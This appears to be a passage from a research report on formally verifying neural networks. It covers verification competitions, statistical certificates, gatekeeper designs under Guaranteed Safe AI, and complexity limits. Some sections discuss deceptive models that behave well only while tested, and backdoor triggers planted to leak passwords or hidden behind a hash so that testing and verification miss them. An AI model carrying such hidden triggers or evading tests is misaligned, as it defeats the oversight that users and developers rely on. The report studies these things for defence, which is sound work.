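| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

All six proofs covered the whole state space. The largest network has roughly 66,000 parameters, but the slowest proof was for a much smaller network and needed three million regions. The physical system can therefore affect proof time more than the size of the network does. Halving the width of every region multiplies the number of regions by 4 in a two-dimensional state space, by 16 in four dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

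The network verified in these experiments is the barrier function, not the controller. If a system has a control input, the barrier condition only has to hold for some permitted action. The proof then shows that a safe action always exists, but other software still has to choose one.

### What the tools solved in 2026

It is simpler to check that a controller behaves correctly for the next few seconds. A tool starts with a set of initial states, bounds the controller's output over that set, and computes every state the system can reach before the controller acts again. Those states become the starting set for the next step. Errors accumulate from step to step, much as they do from layer to layer in a deep network.

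ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, compares tools on such problems. The eighth edition of its category for neural controllers, in 2026, had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table shows selected results from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | Proved by all four tools | 0.1–3.2 s |
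| Quadrotor | Reach a given height and hold it, within 5 s | Proved by two | 33 s and 58 min |
| Airplane | Keep position and angles within limits for 2 s | Disproved by three | 2–7 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after 6 s | Proved by two | 135 s and 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Same | Proved by all four | 2–33 s |
| Cart-pole | Balance the pole after 8 s | Proved by one, for fewer starting states | 227 s |
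| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | Unsolved | – |

The tools gave definite answers on every benchmark except cart-pole and spacecraft docking, though they handled VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, only in a simplified form. Checks of ACAS Xu usually concern a single piece of advice, whereas VerticalCAS tests whether two aircraft come dangerously close over ten seconds. The full version allows the pilot several accelerations at each step, but the tools fixed one rule for choosing among them. With the rule that always picks the middle acceleration, they proved two of the four starting climb rates safe and found violations for the other two.

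The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds takes 500 steps. Only the tool CORA succeeded, after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its original length. For spacecraft docking, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set of reachable states grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the non-linear speed limit.

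These results show that the tools are dependable on small problems. No controller had more than about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Some starting sets were tiny, such as a square 0.05 wide for a car that begins about ten units from its goal. The set of solved problems had barely changed since 2025, and the most notable progress was that one tool became faster.

### Sampling for large vision networks

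Many machines steer by camera, and an image gives a network far too many inputs for this kind of splitting. Yang and colleagues name images as a goal for future work. For large vision networks, part of the field has therefore turned to statistical guarantees, as it did for language models. Hashemi, Johnson and colleagues presented a method at NeurIPS 2025 that estimates the set of outputs a network can reach. It uses conformal inference, a technique for turning random samples into ranges with statistical guarantees.

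In its basic form, the technique works as follows for a network that labels every pixel of an image. The tester first defines a random change to the image, such as noise of limited strength, and uses some trial runs to choose a typical value cₖ and a scale τₖ for each output number yₖ. The tester then draws n new random changes, runs the network on each and computes the score

r = the largest value of |yₖ − cₖ| / τₖ over all outputs k.

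Let R be the largest of the n scores. The box that extends Rτₖ to either side of each cₖ contains all n outputs. The output for one further random change lies in the box with probability at least n/(n + 1). By the same calculation as for prompts, 3,000 samples give 95% confidence that the box contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of random changes. If every output in the box gives a pixel the same label, that label is stable with the same probability.

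Each score is a single number, so the guarantee does not weaken when the network has a million outputs. However, the box may be wide because one unusual output can enlarge it in every direction.

Like a certificate for prompts, this guarantee covers only the chosen distribution, which here is random changes to one image. It gives little protection against an attacker. Real disturbances such as fog or glare may also differ from the sampled noise, and even a deterministic proof over the same set of changes would not cover disturbances outside that set.

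### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a natural-language instruction and produces a robot's movements. It belongs to both lines of research because it contains a language model and controls a machine. The organisers of VNN-COMP named these models as a motivation for verification in the introduction to a January 2026 tutorial.

No one appears to have published a formal verification of a complete vision-language-action model. None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks includes one. These models often have billions of parameters, while the competition's controllers have at most about 1,000 neurons. A proof would also need sets of permitted images and instructions, and a model of the robot's surroundings. The Lumos certificates for vision-language models that advise a self-driving car are related, but they are statistical and cover the advice, not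 the car's movement.

### Dependence on the physical model

The main limit of these proofs is that they apply to equations, which may not match the real machine. Suppose the system in the one-dimensional example actually follows x′ = 1.7x + π(x). Everything the verifier proved about π is still true, and the controller still pushes back by 40 to 60% of the distance. But the state now moves 10 to 30% farther from the target at each step.

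The single pendulum benchmark in ARCH-COMP shows that a verification result can depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. Three tools assumed that the controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and proved the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation with the same network and pendulum equations. Both results can be correct because they assume different timing, so an engineer has to know which timing describes the real device.

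Developers can allow for error in the model by adding a disturbance w and proving the property for every w within a limit. If the one-dimensional system follows x′ = x + π(x) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, then |x′| ≤ 0.6|x| + 0.1. The state may not reach 0, but it eventually stays close to the range from −0.25 to 0.25. Li and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Each disturbance adds another input for the verifier to split, and the limit on w is itself an assumption. The sensors also need a model. Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the starting state but not for noise in the lidar readings.

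Engineers can at least test such assumptions by measuring how a machine responds to a known force. A proof about a controller is therefore more firmly connected to the real world than a proof about embeddings is to the meaning of a sentence.

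## How far the research community changed course

Neural network verification started with controllers and image classifiers, and these still made up most of the field's annual competition in 2026. Some groups took up language models after 2022, but most of them also continued their earlier work.

### What the competition tests

VNN-COMP publishes its benchmarks and results, so different years can be compared directly. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reports 11 teams and 12 scored benchmarks. The 2026 competition also had 11 teams, but it had 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 instances, each made up of one network, one property and a time limit.

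| Application | Benchmarks in 2026 | Instances in 2026 | Examples from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 13 | 1,213 | Handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet photographs, VGGNet-16 |
| Control | 7 | 488 | Controllers trained by reinforcement learning |
| Tests of the verifiers | 4 | 312 | Two-level lattice networks |
| Computer systems and security | 2 | 344 | Database components |
| Power grids and aircraft maintenance | 2 | 131 | Remaining life of aircraft parts |
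| Language | 1 | 1,080 | None |
| Speech and video | 1 | 50 | None |

A few of these classifications are debatable. For example, one controller steers an aircraft from generated images, and one test of the verifiers consists of harder versions of earlier aircraft and image problems.

Language makes up 30% of the instances but only one of the 30 benchmarks. The benchmark count better reflects its weight in the scoring, because the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points regardless of the number of instances. The 1,080 language instances therefore count for as much as the 18 for VGGNet-16, an image classifier.

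The language benchmark is safeNLP, whose sentence classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters. Its developers wrote that verification research had shown "a notable lack of focus" on language, and cited the spread of chatbots as a reason to change that. The benchmark is now easy for the leading tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the verifier written with a coding agent, both solved all 1,080 instances, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662.

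SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, also found all 662 counterexamples and proved 161 of the 418 true properties. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. safeNLP no longer separates the two best tools, but it affected the ranking below them. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, lost points for 86 wrong or unsupported answers on this benchmark. Without those penalties it would have finished third instead of fourth, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

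The vision transformers in the competition are closer to language models in architecture, although they classify photographs. The two networks have two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They use batch normalisation, which is easier to verify than the layer normalisation in most language models. Their developers removed most images for which an attack succeeded or a basic CROWN-like method gave a proof. Of the remaining 200 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck proved 111.

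ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark and received the highest score. This is weak evidence that the problem is solved. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because its developers had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples. ACT also solved only 49 of 200 instances on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and it lost points elsewhere for ten wrong or unsupported answers.

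### No model that generates text

None of the 30 benchmarks contains a model that generates text. Several include generative networks, but these produce images, such as a camera view of a vehicle at a given distance.

The benchmark closest to a conversational system is smart_turn_multimodal_2026. The competition report does not describe its network, but the name matches *Smart Turn Multimodal*, a model with about 20 million parameters that uses sound and video to predict whether a speaker has finished talking, so that a voice assistant can reply at the right time. It extends Pipecat's *Smart Turn v3.x*, which analyses audio rather than a transcript. Both models contain part of Whisper, a speech recognition transformer, but neither outputs text. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples for all 50 instances in the benchmark.

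VNN-COMP 2026 had no benchmark with a text-generating model, apparently because nobody submitted one. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating tool builders vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. Every benchmark submitted in 2026 received a vote, so voting excluded none. The organisers had invited proposals, and VNN-COMP's January tutorial included a session on how to create and submit a benchmark.

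Size alone does not explain the gap either, because the smallest GPT-2 has fewer parameters than VGGNet-16. The next-token checks by Zhang and colleagues would also fit within the competition's six-hour compute limit per benchmark. But those checks rely on sampled error terms, and CROWN certified almost nothing beyond the first block. Researchers have little reason to propose a benchmark on which every sound tool would probably return "unknown".

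### Progress on older problems

Between 2022 and 2026, the competitors improved mainly on problems already in the competition. Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days or never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN also solved every instance for VGGNet-16, which was part of the competition in 2022.

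Even the new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, has so far been used mainly for older applications, although Roy and colleagues mention attention mechanisms as one possible use. Four of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in this format. Three are control benchmarks, two of which use ACAS Xu networks, and the fourth is the speech and video benchmark.

The organisers' plans do not mention language models. Ladner and colleagues want to track progress from year to year, reduce how much tools are tuned to particular benchmarks, and test soundness more strictly. In the long term, they want tools to support each report that a property holds with a proof that others can check. They also hope the new format will encourage harder benchmarks, which could include language models.

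These figures probably understate recent work on language, because the competition reuses benchmarks for years. Sixteen of the 30 benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names. A tool's entry also does not necessarily reflect its developers' research. For example, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich have published work on GPT-2, but their tool CORA did not take part in the vision transformer benchmark.

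### Meetings

The Symposium on AI Verification, which hosts the competition, is a small meeting with a broad scope. The 2026 proceedings, *AI Verification*, contain 17 full papers and four short papers on competition tools, selected from 34 submissions. Each full paper changes a topic's share by about six percentage points, so small differences between years would mean little.

The symposium covers formal methods for AI and AI for formal methods. The second area includes using AI to verify software or design controllers, which does not require verifying the AI itself. The symposium still includes both traditional verification and the study of model internals. One 2026 paper was about choosing the settings of α,β-CROWN automatically, and another was about verifying graph neural networks, which process networks of linked objects. Tetkova gave an invited talk on interpreting, probing and steering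 the internal representations of models.

Other work on AI and verification appears at machine learning conferences. In April 2026, Lee, Shah and colleagues ran *VerifAI-2*, the second workshop on "AI Verification in the Wild", at the International Conference on Learning Representations. None of its six organisers is among the 2026 VNN-COMP report's nine authors, but the programme included Gagandeep Singh and three co-authors, including BEAVER's two lead authors. Research on language models can therefore grow without changing the figures for VNN-COMP or the symposium.

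### Groups that changed direction

Of the 11 tools in the 2022 competition, only α,β-CROWN and nnenum returned in 2026. α,β-CROWN came first in 2022. MN-BaB, from Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, came second that year, and Marabou, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford, came seventh. Neither ETH Zurich nor Stanford had a team in 2026.

Among the researchers considered here, Singh made the clearest move towards language models. In 2019 he, Vechev and others published DeepPoly, a method that the α,β-CROWN team describes as mathematically equivalent to CROWN. From 2024 his group at the University of Illinois published Lumos, BEAVER and the LLMCert certifiers, none of which computes bounds for a model's layers. Chaudhary and colleagues give loose bounds and secret weights among their reasons for certifying models as black boxes.

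Language models became a major new topic for Singh, but he also continued his older work. His group's Sail produces rules for bound propagation, and in 2024 he co-authored a paper on verifying networks used in computer systems.

Huan Zhang, who leads the α,β-CROWN team at the same university, followed almost the opposite path. He was already working on text in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, as a co-author of Shi and colleagues' paper on verifying transformers. His team later continued to work on bound propagation, extended branch and bound to more kinds of function, and took up control as a major new application, with stability proofs for controllers. The transformers it contributed to VNN-COMP classify images.

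At Stanford, Clark Barrett moved towards AI-written code. He was on the Marabou team in 2022 and co-authored Clover in 2023. In 2026 Centaur, the Stanford centre he directs, held an event with talks on autoformalisation (translating informal statements into formal ones), automatic proofs in Lean, and solvers for logical formulas. Reluplex, published in 2017, was itself an extension of such solvers, so Barrett's recent work applies an older speciality to a new source of code and proofs.

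Vechev's group had also worked on text before 2022. Its DeepT verifier certified small transformers in 2021, and MN-BaB followed a year later. The competition records show that the group stopped entering, but not whether it stopped this research or why.

Two other groups joined the competition after 2022 and then took up language models. Althoff introduced CORA in 2015 to compute which states a physical system can reach, and his group later extended it to neural networks. The group published certificates for text classifiers in 2025 and the comparison of GPT-2 with sparse autoencoders in 2026. The earlier work continued throughout. Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools, including CORA, on neural controllers in 2026. CORA also came sixth in VNN-COMP, where it solved 83% of the safeNLP instances.

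ThanhVu Nguyen's group at George Mason University made a smaller change. The description of NeuralSAT in the 2026 competition report cites 11 of the group's papers, all from 2023 or later. Only *ZonoGPT* names a language model in its title. The others cover topics such as faster search, splitting a network into parts, and proofs that a separate program can check. Language models are therefore a recent addition to the group's work, which is still mostly on general verification.

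Some groups expanded in other directions. NNV's developers at Vanderbilt University added support for graph neural networks, video, fairness properties and changes to a network's weights. They also added the sampling method of Hashemi, Johnson and colleagues for large vision networks.

A university's research topics can also change because people join or leave. Haoze Wu represented Marabou from Stanford in 2022, and by 2026 he was at Amherst College, where he co-authored the competition report. Zhang was at Carnegie Mellon University in 2022, before he led α,β-CROWN from Illinois. A university may disappear from the rankings because one researcher left, and a new topic may begin with a new student while the rest of the group continues as before. Publications show that several established groups added language models to their research, but not how many researchers gave up other work to study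 them.

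## Whether turning away from model internals was justified

This change of direction was only partly a retreat. No verification group had proved anything about the internals of a large language model, so none gave up a method that worked at that scale. The transformers that Shi and colleagues verified in 2020 had up to three layers and classified short reviews. Most attempts to verify real language models came later. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff describe their 2026 results as the first formal guarantees for the interpretation of large language models, as far as they know, but add that verifiers do not yet scale to a full model.

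Some individual researchers did change direction. Singh moved from bound propagation to black-box certificates. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who used a model's internals to shorten proofs in 2024, co-wrote Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which is about proofs for ordinary software. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the field should have put more effort into internals after 2022.

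### Reasons to work elsewhere

The most basic reason is the lack of a specification. Even if a verifier could check any property of any language model in one second, a developer who wanted to prove that a model never gives harmful medical advice would still have to define harmful advice mathematically. Koomullil separates two goals that people often confuse. "Semantic verification" would show that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct, which requires a formal description of the world. He instead attempts "computational verification", which shows only that a calculation meets its specification, for example that the documents support exactly 82.3% of an answer's claims by weight.

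The lack of a specification is a good reason to doubt strong guarantees about conversation, but black-box methods have the same problem. BEAVER and the LLMCert certifiers also need a definition of failure, which they take from an oracle. A verifier of internals could in principle do the same. If the oracle is a neural network, a developer could attach it to the language model and verify the two as one network. Some useful properties need no oracle, such as the requirement that a compressed model always chooses the same next token as the original. The lack of a specification would also matter much less if researchers found a precisely defined internal quantity that reliably separated honest replies from deceptive ones.

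A second reason is that the bounds are too loose. Nazeri and colleagues write that existing formal verification is "not readily applicable" to language models, partly because their inputs and outputs are so large. The GPT-2 results support this for current models, since every certificate beyond the first block relies on sampled error terms. But training and architecture also affect how loose the bounds are. Developers have trained small networks to have tight bounds, and Somani removed layer normalisation from a model the size of GPT-2 with little loss in prediction quality. This argument would be much weaker if a language model trained for verification from the start predicted text almost as well as an ordinary one, and stronger if it predicted text much worse.

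Secret weights are a weaker reason for turning away from model internals, because developers could verify their own models. They would still need to give outsiders such as customers evidence that the proof is valid and that it applies to the model they are actually using. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might eventually provide this evidence. Researchers can also work on models with public weights, as most of those who study internals already do.

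The strongest practical reason for turning away from model internals is that the same effort produces usable guarantees elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Users of those libraries benefit from the proofs, whereas no user yet relies on a certificate for GPT-2. But this comparison depends on the price of expert labour, which coding agents lower, as Vibecheck shows. A group may therefore be able to study internals without giving up much other work.

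### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers argue that strong safety guarantees do not require proofs about a network's internals. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the best-known version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings and how uncertain those effects are
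- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

In one design, a "gatekeeper" checks each output before it takes effect. Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule for a power grid. The world model describes demand, the weather and how lines can fail. The specification limits the probability of a blackout in the next hour to one in a million. The gatekeeper carries out the schedule only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification under the world model. Because the proof is about the schedule, the size and motives of the AI that wrote it don't matter.

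The guarantee can be no more reliable than the world model. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the grid is in a condition the model leaves out, the risk of a blackout can be about one in 1,000, even if the proof is correct. Engineers have long accepted this limit. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of the navigation system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. The tool ruled out certain design errors, but it could not show that the rover would land safely, because that also depended on the atmosphere, the terrain and the physical hardware.

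Engineers have good equations for power grids and can measure how far reality departs from them. Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. The proof would need a model of how unfamiliar DNA sequences affect people. In 2022, a leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simplified bacterium. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

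Conversation is another difficult case, because whether a reply misleads someone depends on what the reader already believes and does next, and even a true statement can mislead when taken out of context. A world model for a chatbot would therefore have to include its readers. Guaranteed Safe AI is most plausible for machines and software, and least plausible for the open-ended conversations most people have with language models. Better world models would make it applicable to more cases, and a tested model of even one biological hazard would be a significant sign of progress.

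### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched the largest test of these ideas that this report describes, Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The programme was also meant to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools.

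ARIA cancelled the training work in late 2025. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November, Dalrymple said the programme would probably have selected no team, because ordinary progress in AI was likely to provide many of the same abilities soon. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for the training work went to tools for modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

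ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as energy and supply chains. According to the programme's official page, *Safeguarded AI*, the projects were supposed to show that access through a gatekeeper is much safer than open access to a general chatbot. That argument assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, which ARIA now considers false. The first round continued as planned.

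By December 2026 the programme was concentrating on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. An earlier American programme, which included a crewed helicopter, is an encouraging precedent. Ammann notes that its formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The British programme is due to end in late 2027.

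These changes are weak evidence against verifying model internals, because that was never the programme's main aim, though some of its projects do concern neural networks. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project on the logical foundations of verified machine learning, led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, and a closed one on faster calculations for neural network verification. Alessandro Abate, one of Nazeri's co-authors, leads another active project, on certifying AI agents. The programme's history is more informative about gatekeepers. Its leaders still expect the technical work to succeed, but they no longer expect developers to adopt gatekeepers in time to control access to dangerous AI.

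### What proofs around the model leave out

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make one of the strongest published cases for proof in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They call proof "humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGIs", meaning AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is weak because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and because a deceptive system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. These authors want proofs about systems and outputs rather than about every layer of a network, but their objection to testing also applies to the statistical certificates that part of the verification field adopted.

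Suppose, for example, that somebody trains a model to leak passwords whenever a prompt begins with three particular tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a prompt of random tokens has about a one in 127 trillion chance of starting with those three. A tester who draws 3 million random prompts will almost certainly see no failure and can correctly certify a failure rate below one in a million, even though the person who planted the trigger can make the model fail every time.

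Current proofs about internals would not find the trigger either. They usually cover the neighbourhood of one prompt, and a prompt with the trigger lies far outside it. To exclude all such triggers, a verifier would have to cover every possible prompt, which researchers have done only for toy models. The field therefore had no such protection to lose when it turned to other work, though it gave up a chance to develop it. To estimate the value of that chance, researchers could plant triggers in small language models and compare how many are found by analysis of internals, sampling and automated attacks. If analysis of internals regularly found triggers that the other two missed, the case for more work on internals would be much stronger.

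Verifying the code a model writes does not verify how the model behaves in conversation. A model can write a provably correct sorting program and then lie to its user about something else. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software, but says that it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". He adds that restricting AI to such uses would be uncompetitive, because people want generally capable systems. Koomullil describes similar limits to his certificates for the software around a model. They are not intended for open-ended writing, and they cannot catch a false statement if the model repeats it consistently and corrupted source documents support it.

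The separation between code and conduct is also incomplete. As AI writes more of the code and proofs, people have to concentrate on the specifications, but they often ask a model to write or explain those too. If the model misdescribes a specification, people can approve a bad program even though its proofs are valid. Ammann acknowledges a version of this problem. Her programme does not require blind trust in AI agents, but how much they can contribute "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". Alignment and reliability would matter less if people could check specifications well without help from the model that wrote them, and more if specifications became too long for anyone to read.

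### Heuristic explanations

A third position is that researchers should keep studying internals but stop requiring proof. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, described this position in 2024. Partly in response to the work on compact proofs, he concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, and he proposed looking for heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation is a mathematical object that, like a proof, accounts for a network's behaviour in terms of its weights, but it can rely on default assumptions that may turn out to be wrong.

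The most important default in a heuristic estimate is that quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose 100 small errors inside a network are each either +1 or −1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100, because all the errors might have the same sign. If they are independent, the total is typically around 10. A heuristic estimate starts from this smaller figure and rises only if someone points out a connection between the errors. This addresses the problem Gross and colleagues had, where assuming the worst combination of errors made the guarantee useless.

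Hilton also suggested a way to score explanations, which he calls surprise accounting. The score is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the bits of surprise that remain once it is known, and a lower score is better. For example, a small circuit might output 1 for all 1,024 of its possible inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the circuit and gives each output a 50% chance of being 1 has 1,024 bits of surprise. If stating that the circuit computes "x or not x" takes 20 bits, the total falls to 20 bits, because that explanation leaves no surprise.

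Such explanations could help estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in any sample. Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested related methods on small language models in 2024. One method extrapolated from the model's internal and output values, and another searched for inputs that caused the rare output. Both did better than plain sampling, but the search did better than the extrapolation. Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate.

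That objection is most serious for hidden triggers. A planted trigger is a connection between parts of a network that somebody has tried to conceal. Heuristic explanations assume by default that those parts are independent, so they will miss the trigger unless they include that connection. They therefore seem better suited to accidental failures than to sabotage. This position would be much more attractive if a method predicted rare failures in a full-sized language model and researchers later found them.

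### Computational hardness

People sometimes argue that complexity theory had already ruled out verifying large networks. This argument starts from a proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They proved this by reduction from 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃".

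A simplified version of the reduction gives the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The clause above becomes

1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂),

which is 0 if x₃ is 1 and the other two are 0, and is 1 for every other combination of zeros and ones. To discourage values in between, the network also computes a penalty x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable. The penalty is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The output is the sum of the clauses minus the sum of the penalties. With m clauses it can reach m only if some assignment satisfies all of them. Proving that the output always stays below m is therefore the same as proving that the clauses cannot all be true together. If P differs from NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every network.

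NP-completeness alone does not determine how much time verification takes. To be more precise, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above 0. If ETH is true, the reduction implies that some networks with n inputs take exponential time to verify. Under a stronger version, for every ε above 0 there is some clause length for which no algorithm can solve every instance in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps, so the time needed approaches the 2ⁿ steps of trying every assignment as clauses get longer.

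Both hypotheses are false. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026. For n variables and m clauses, it takes time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted ETH separately, and Lean has checked versions of both results. Every lower bound that assumed ETH, including any for neural networks, is now unsupported. The NP-completeness result still holds because it doesn't depend on ETH, and P versus NP is still open.

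The refutation does not make verification faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that OpenAI's fastest algorithm is the same as exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. The reduction turns 3-SAT problems into networks, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A fast 3-SAT algorithm, however, would speed up verification only if networks could be translated into 3-SAT without becoming much larger. A practical algorithm with such a translation would matter far more for verification than the refutation does.

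Worst-case hardness means that some networks are hard to verify, including ones built to encode difficult logic puzzles, but it does not show that trained networks are among them. Each ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, yet three verifiers solved every ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 competition. The hardness theorem applies to both these networks and language models, so it cannot explain why the field succeeded with one and not the other. Similarly, no algorithm can decide whether every possible program is correct, yet people regularly verify programs, often by writing them in a way that makes the proof easier.

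Proof length may be a more lasting obstacle than the time needed to find a proof. Complexity theorists generally expect that NP differs from coNP, a related class that contains the problem of proving that no counterexample exists. If so, some true properties of networks have no short proof, and better proof-finding AI would not help with those. No one knows whether useful properties of trained language models are among them. Researchers could learn more by measuring how the shortest known proofs grow as models of the same design get larger.

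The difficulty of verification matters most when someone wants a network to be hard to analyse. A ReLU network can imitate any logical circuit, so a saboteur could make a model compute a cryptographic hash of each prompt and misbehave only when the hash matches a stored value. Finding the trigger would be as hard as reversing the hash. A sound verifier could still be useful, because it would return "unknown" rather than a false proof. A buyer could then refuse any model without a proof, but that policy would work only if honest developers could build capable language models that a verifier can prove safe, and nobody has yet done so.
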